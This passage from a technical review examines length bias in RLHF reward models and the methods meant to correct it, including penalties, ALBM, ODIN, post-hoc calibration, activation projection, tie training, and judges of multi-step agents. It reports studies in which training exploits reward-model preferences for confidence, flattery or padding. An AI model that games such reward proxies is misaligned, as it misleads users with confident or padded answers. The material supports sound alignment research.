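| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The stronger length penalty shortened answers, but the model got more open questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when a correction stops one feature from earning reward, training may exploit another that still does. They attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models already favouring confident answers. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when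 that answer began with an expression of doubt.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The 95 per cent interval for open-question accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is wide, from 29 to 52 per cent, and the experiment used one reward model and one policy. Training had added only 12 tokens, so the penalty had little bias to remove, and at $\lambda=8$ it pushed answers well below their original length.

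A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who other forum users had said were in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the request. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

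They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. The features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, each with variance one. The correction then changes the average of any other feature after training by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. The table shows four starting models with $\beta=1$.

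| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed from them is also the same. But the correction improves quality for the first two starting models and reduces it for the others. In the last row, people value length because longer answers contain more of what they want. In the training experiment, confidence rose instead of falling, which would fit a negative correlation between length and confidence.

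Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy, or at least picking the best of many answers, with both the original and the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models. They also recommend measuring quality, confidence and flattery as well as length, and trying weaker corrections if quality falls. An improvement at a lower strength would show that the correction had been too strong, while no improvement at any strength would suggest that it had removed something useful. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

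### Separate outputs for length and quality

Another approach trains one part of the reward model to absorb the effect of length, then discards that part before policy training. Shen and colleagues trained a large network and a small one together to predict human choices from their combined output. They gave the small network a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text. They expected it to learn simple patterns such as length, leaving the large network to learn what people wanted. However, the method doesn't measure length, so the small network could also absorb other simple features, including useful ones.

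ODIN, a method from 2024, instead gives one network two outputs and trains the quality output to be uncorrelated with length. Bu and colleagues object that this treats every request alike. Their own method, ALBM, keeps both outputs and adds a third, which reads only the request and decides how much length should count. The final score is

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the quality output, $\ell$ the length output and $w$ the weight for that request. During training, one term in the loss pushes the correlation between $q$ and length towards zero and the correlation between $\ell$ and length upwards.

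The study compared ALBM with ODIN and with a method that balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. It used answer pairs from WebGPT, a set of human judgements of answers to questions, and divided them into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive | Policy's mean length |
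|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The uncorrected model did worse than guessing on length-neutral pairs. Balancing and ODIN fixed much of this but more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, and overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods removed a real human preference for length. ALBM did better on both counts, though its overall accuracy was only one point above the uncorrected model's.

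The way the two groups were formed weakens this conclusion. Any model that favours length will do well on a group made up largely of pairs in which people chose the longer answer, whatever their reasons for choosing it. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, but the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so a length shortcut that works on one set will also work on the other.

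As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each trained policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. ALBM's policy won 37 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent, ODIN's won 28 and lost 31, and the balanced-data policy won 25 and lost 45. ODIN's policy was ahead on length-neutral requests (30 wins to 22 losses) but behind on length-sensitive ones (26 to 40), which is consistent with its having lost some useful length.

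But the judge in this test may also favour long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language-model judges compare each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This prevents a model from winning by writing more, but it also gives no credit for choosing a better length.

### Correcting the score after training

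Retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute, so some methods adjust its scores instead. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate how the score varies with length and subtract the estimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a related method that uses a small additional model to learn this relationship, because it may not be linear. The paper reports improvements on several benchmarks and a smaller difference in length between the answers that the corrected reward scores higher and those it scores lower.

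Subtracting a length curve fitted across answers to many requests can overcorrect. Suppose the score rises by 0.010 per word across all answers, mainly because requests that need long answers also get higher scores. Among answers to the same request, it rises by only 0.002 per word. Subtracting 0.010 per word would turn that small bonus into a penalty of 0.008 per word.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they retested Huang and colleagues' method. The average pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so the method appeared to work. The table instead shows the correlation among answers to the same request. The last column covers Fein and colleagues' method, which works inside the reward model.

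| Reward model | Uncorrected | Fitted curve subtracted | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

With the fitted curve, three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting for all five, and a weaker correction might have avoided the reversal. On school mathematics problems, the same method left all five models favouring longer answers, and one became 3.6 percentage points less accurate at selecting a correct answer from 64 candidates.

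Fein and colleagues use pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one verbose. They average the reward model's internal activations for each kind of answer, then scale the difference between the averages to a unit vector $p$, which represents verbosity. Before the model computes its score, they remove the component along $p$ by replacing the activations $h$ with $h-(p^\top h)\,p$. Using only correct answers is meant to let the method remove the effect of verbosity while keeping the effect of correctness.

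It did so without much harm to the reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. On the mathematics problems, average accuracy in selecting correct answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but essentially all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended requests, where nobody can check which answer is correct. For those requests, the same direction in the network could also represent detail that people want.

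### Altered and matched training pairs

Even after the data is balanced, long and short answers may still differ in quality. A more direct method is to write new answers for training. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes training on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with different content but similar lengths, so that the model can learn the effects of length and content separately. According to the paper, this reduced length bias in the reward and made the trained policy more concise.

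If the rewriting works as intended, a model trained on these pairs can still reward length that adds content. But if the longer version also adds a useful example, the model learns to ignore the example along with the extra words. The model also can't learn from these pairs that some readers prefer a short answer to a longer one with the same content, unless people relabel them.

### Training on ties

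Tie training uses pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a feature that should not matter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They first ask why a model relies on an irrelevant feature at all. If quality and length are the only two features and score differences are small, the weight that training gives to length is

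$$\theta_{\text{len}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{qq}\,\mu_{\text{len}}-\sigma_{q,\text{len}}\,\mu_q}{\sigma_{qq}\,\sigma_{\text{len},\text{len}}-\sigma_{q,\text{len}}^2}.$$

Here $\mu_q$ and $\mu_{\text{len}}$ are the average differences in quality and length between preferred and rejected answers, and each $\sigma$ is the average product of two such differences. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is generally not zero if preferred answers are longer on average or if length is correlated with quality. They conclude that more data from the same source will not remove this weight.

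This is consistent with the earlier argument that enough data removes the effect of an irrelevant clock. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward that ignores length, preferred answers are longer only to the extent that length correlates with quality. The two terms in the numerator then cancel, and the weight is zero. The theorem covers cases where they don't cancel, for example because labellers are influenced by length or judge by something missing from the model's inputs.

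Tie training adds pairs in which each answer wins half the time. If the model's score gap on such a pair is $m$, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. The loss is lowest at $m=0$. A gap of 2 costs 1.13 and no gap costs 0.69, so training pushes the model towards indifference. Because the answers have the same quality, this push reduces the weight on the irrelevant feature directly. The strict version of ReCouPLe works similarly, by penalising reward differences that the labeller's reason does not explain.

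Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues showed that the strength of a tie's push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two answers' scores. A tie with a gap of 4 therefore pushes almost ten times as hard as one with a gap of 0.2, if the answers themselves differ by the same amount in both pairs. They train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score a pool of ties, and add the ties with the largest gaps to the ordinary comparisons to train a new model.

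In one experiment, a small Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance and star rating, and on a random amount hidden from the model. In training, seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, usually looked better for the better hotel. The test data reversed this pattern. Accuracy was 30.5 per cent without ties, 74.6 per cent with 500 randomly chosen ties, 92.1 per cent with 500 selected ties and 95.3 per cent with all 2,000.

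In the second experiment, safe answers usually contained more of a certain emoji than unsafe ones, and the test again reversed the pattern. Training on 500 selected ties gave 68.4 per cent accuracy on this test, compared with 59.3 per cent for 500 random ones. Training on all the ties reduced accuracy on ordinary data from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent, because the emoji helped predict the labels there.

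Continuing to train the original hotel model with all the ties, instead of starting afresh, raised its accuracy from 73.4 to 86.9 per cent on a test where the irrelevant fields carried no information. But the model had not stopped using those fields, since its average squared score gap between equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8. Training afresh reduced the gap to 0.5.

Moya and colleagues did not test the method on length. They mention verbosity only as an example of a fault that a developer might notice in a trained model and then correct with ties. It is easy to remove emojis from an answer without changing its value, but harder to change its length that way. If a shorter version omits a useful detail, labeling the pair a tie would teach the model that the detail has no value. If a longer version adds padding, it is worse for a reader in a hurry, and a tie would teach the model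 not to penalize padding.

The method's theory assumes that people's preferences don't change when only the irrelevant feature does. Moya and colleagues anticipate the objection that labellers may respond to that feature. They reply that a feature is spurious because the designer has decided it should not affect the model's behaviour, even if it influences labellers. That is reasonable for emojis, but for length it means the designer decides how much length is worth.

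The ties also depend on someone being able to judge quality. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this research, a reader asks what happens if developers can only tell whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. One reply was that tie training can't take a model beyond that standard but would still reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance. Such ties could remove a preference for padding that careful labellers recognise, but not for padding that fools them.

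A method called RRM does not require naming the irrelevant feature. It takes two answers written for other requests and labels them as a tie for the current one. Neither answer is relevant, so the reward model learns that length alone does not make an answer better. But the two answers usually differ in content as well, and Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover such pairs.

### Agents that act over many steps

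Developers can score the actions of an agent that fixes software or uses websites in two ways. A judge that reads the whole record and gives one score resembles a reward model for text. A step-level reward model scores each action separately, so it matters again how the scores are combined. Adding them brings back the step-count term. Multiplying them, as if each were the probability that a step is correct, favours short attempts: at 0.98 per step, ten steps score 0.82 and fifty score 0.36. Taking the lowest score also favours short attempts, because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

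The experiments on text scored single answers, and Lamparth and colleagues' theory treats a whole answer as one action, so neither shows how strongly step count predicts success in software or web tasks, or whether learned judges and step-level reward models use it. The relationship could easily run in a different direction than it does in text. A successful agent can stop when it has finished, while a stuck agent may repeat itself until it runs out of steps. If most failures end this way, the longest attempts will mostly be failures, and a judge trained on such data could learn to penalise length.

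Such a judge could be wrong about which attempt at a given task is better. In the invented example below, an agent attempts easy and hard tasks equally often. It is hasty in half of its attempts and careful in the rest.

| Task | Approach | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hasty | 6 | 80% |
| Easy | Careful | 12 | 95% |
| Hard | Hasty | 20 | 20% |
| Hard | Careful | 40 | 50% |

Attempts of up to 12 steps succeed 87.5 per cent of the time and longer ones only 35 per cent, even though the longer approach succeeds more often on each task. This is because harder tasks need more steps and have a lower success rate. An agent can't make its task easier, so training it on a reward that favours short attempts will make it hasty. Fitting a length correction to answers from many different requests is the same error.

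The step limit can also change the relationship. With a limit of 30 steps, the careful approach would always fail on the hard task, and the hasty one would be the better choice. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents can lose their advantage when they have few turns, which suggests that real agents sometimes need their extra steps. A judge trained under one limit could therefore learn a penalty or bonus that is wrong under another.

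Researchers could adapt the test proposed above for human labellers, which adds harmless waiting to a recording, by inserting harmless steps into a finished attempt and checking whether a judge's score changes. One such step would be opening a file that the agent has already read. Successes and failures would need separate tests, as in the length-only audit of human-labelled segments, because a judge may treat extra steps as thoroughness in one case and as wandering in the other. A lower score would not always be an error. If each step costs money or keeps a user waiting, the padded attempt is worse, and researchers would need to check whether the judge deducts the right amount.
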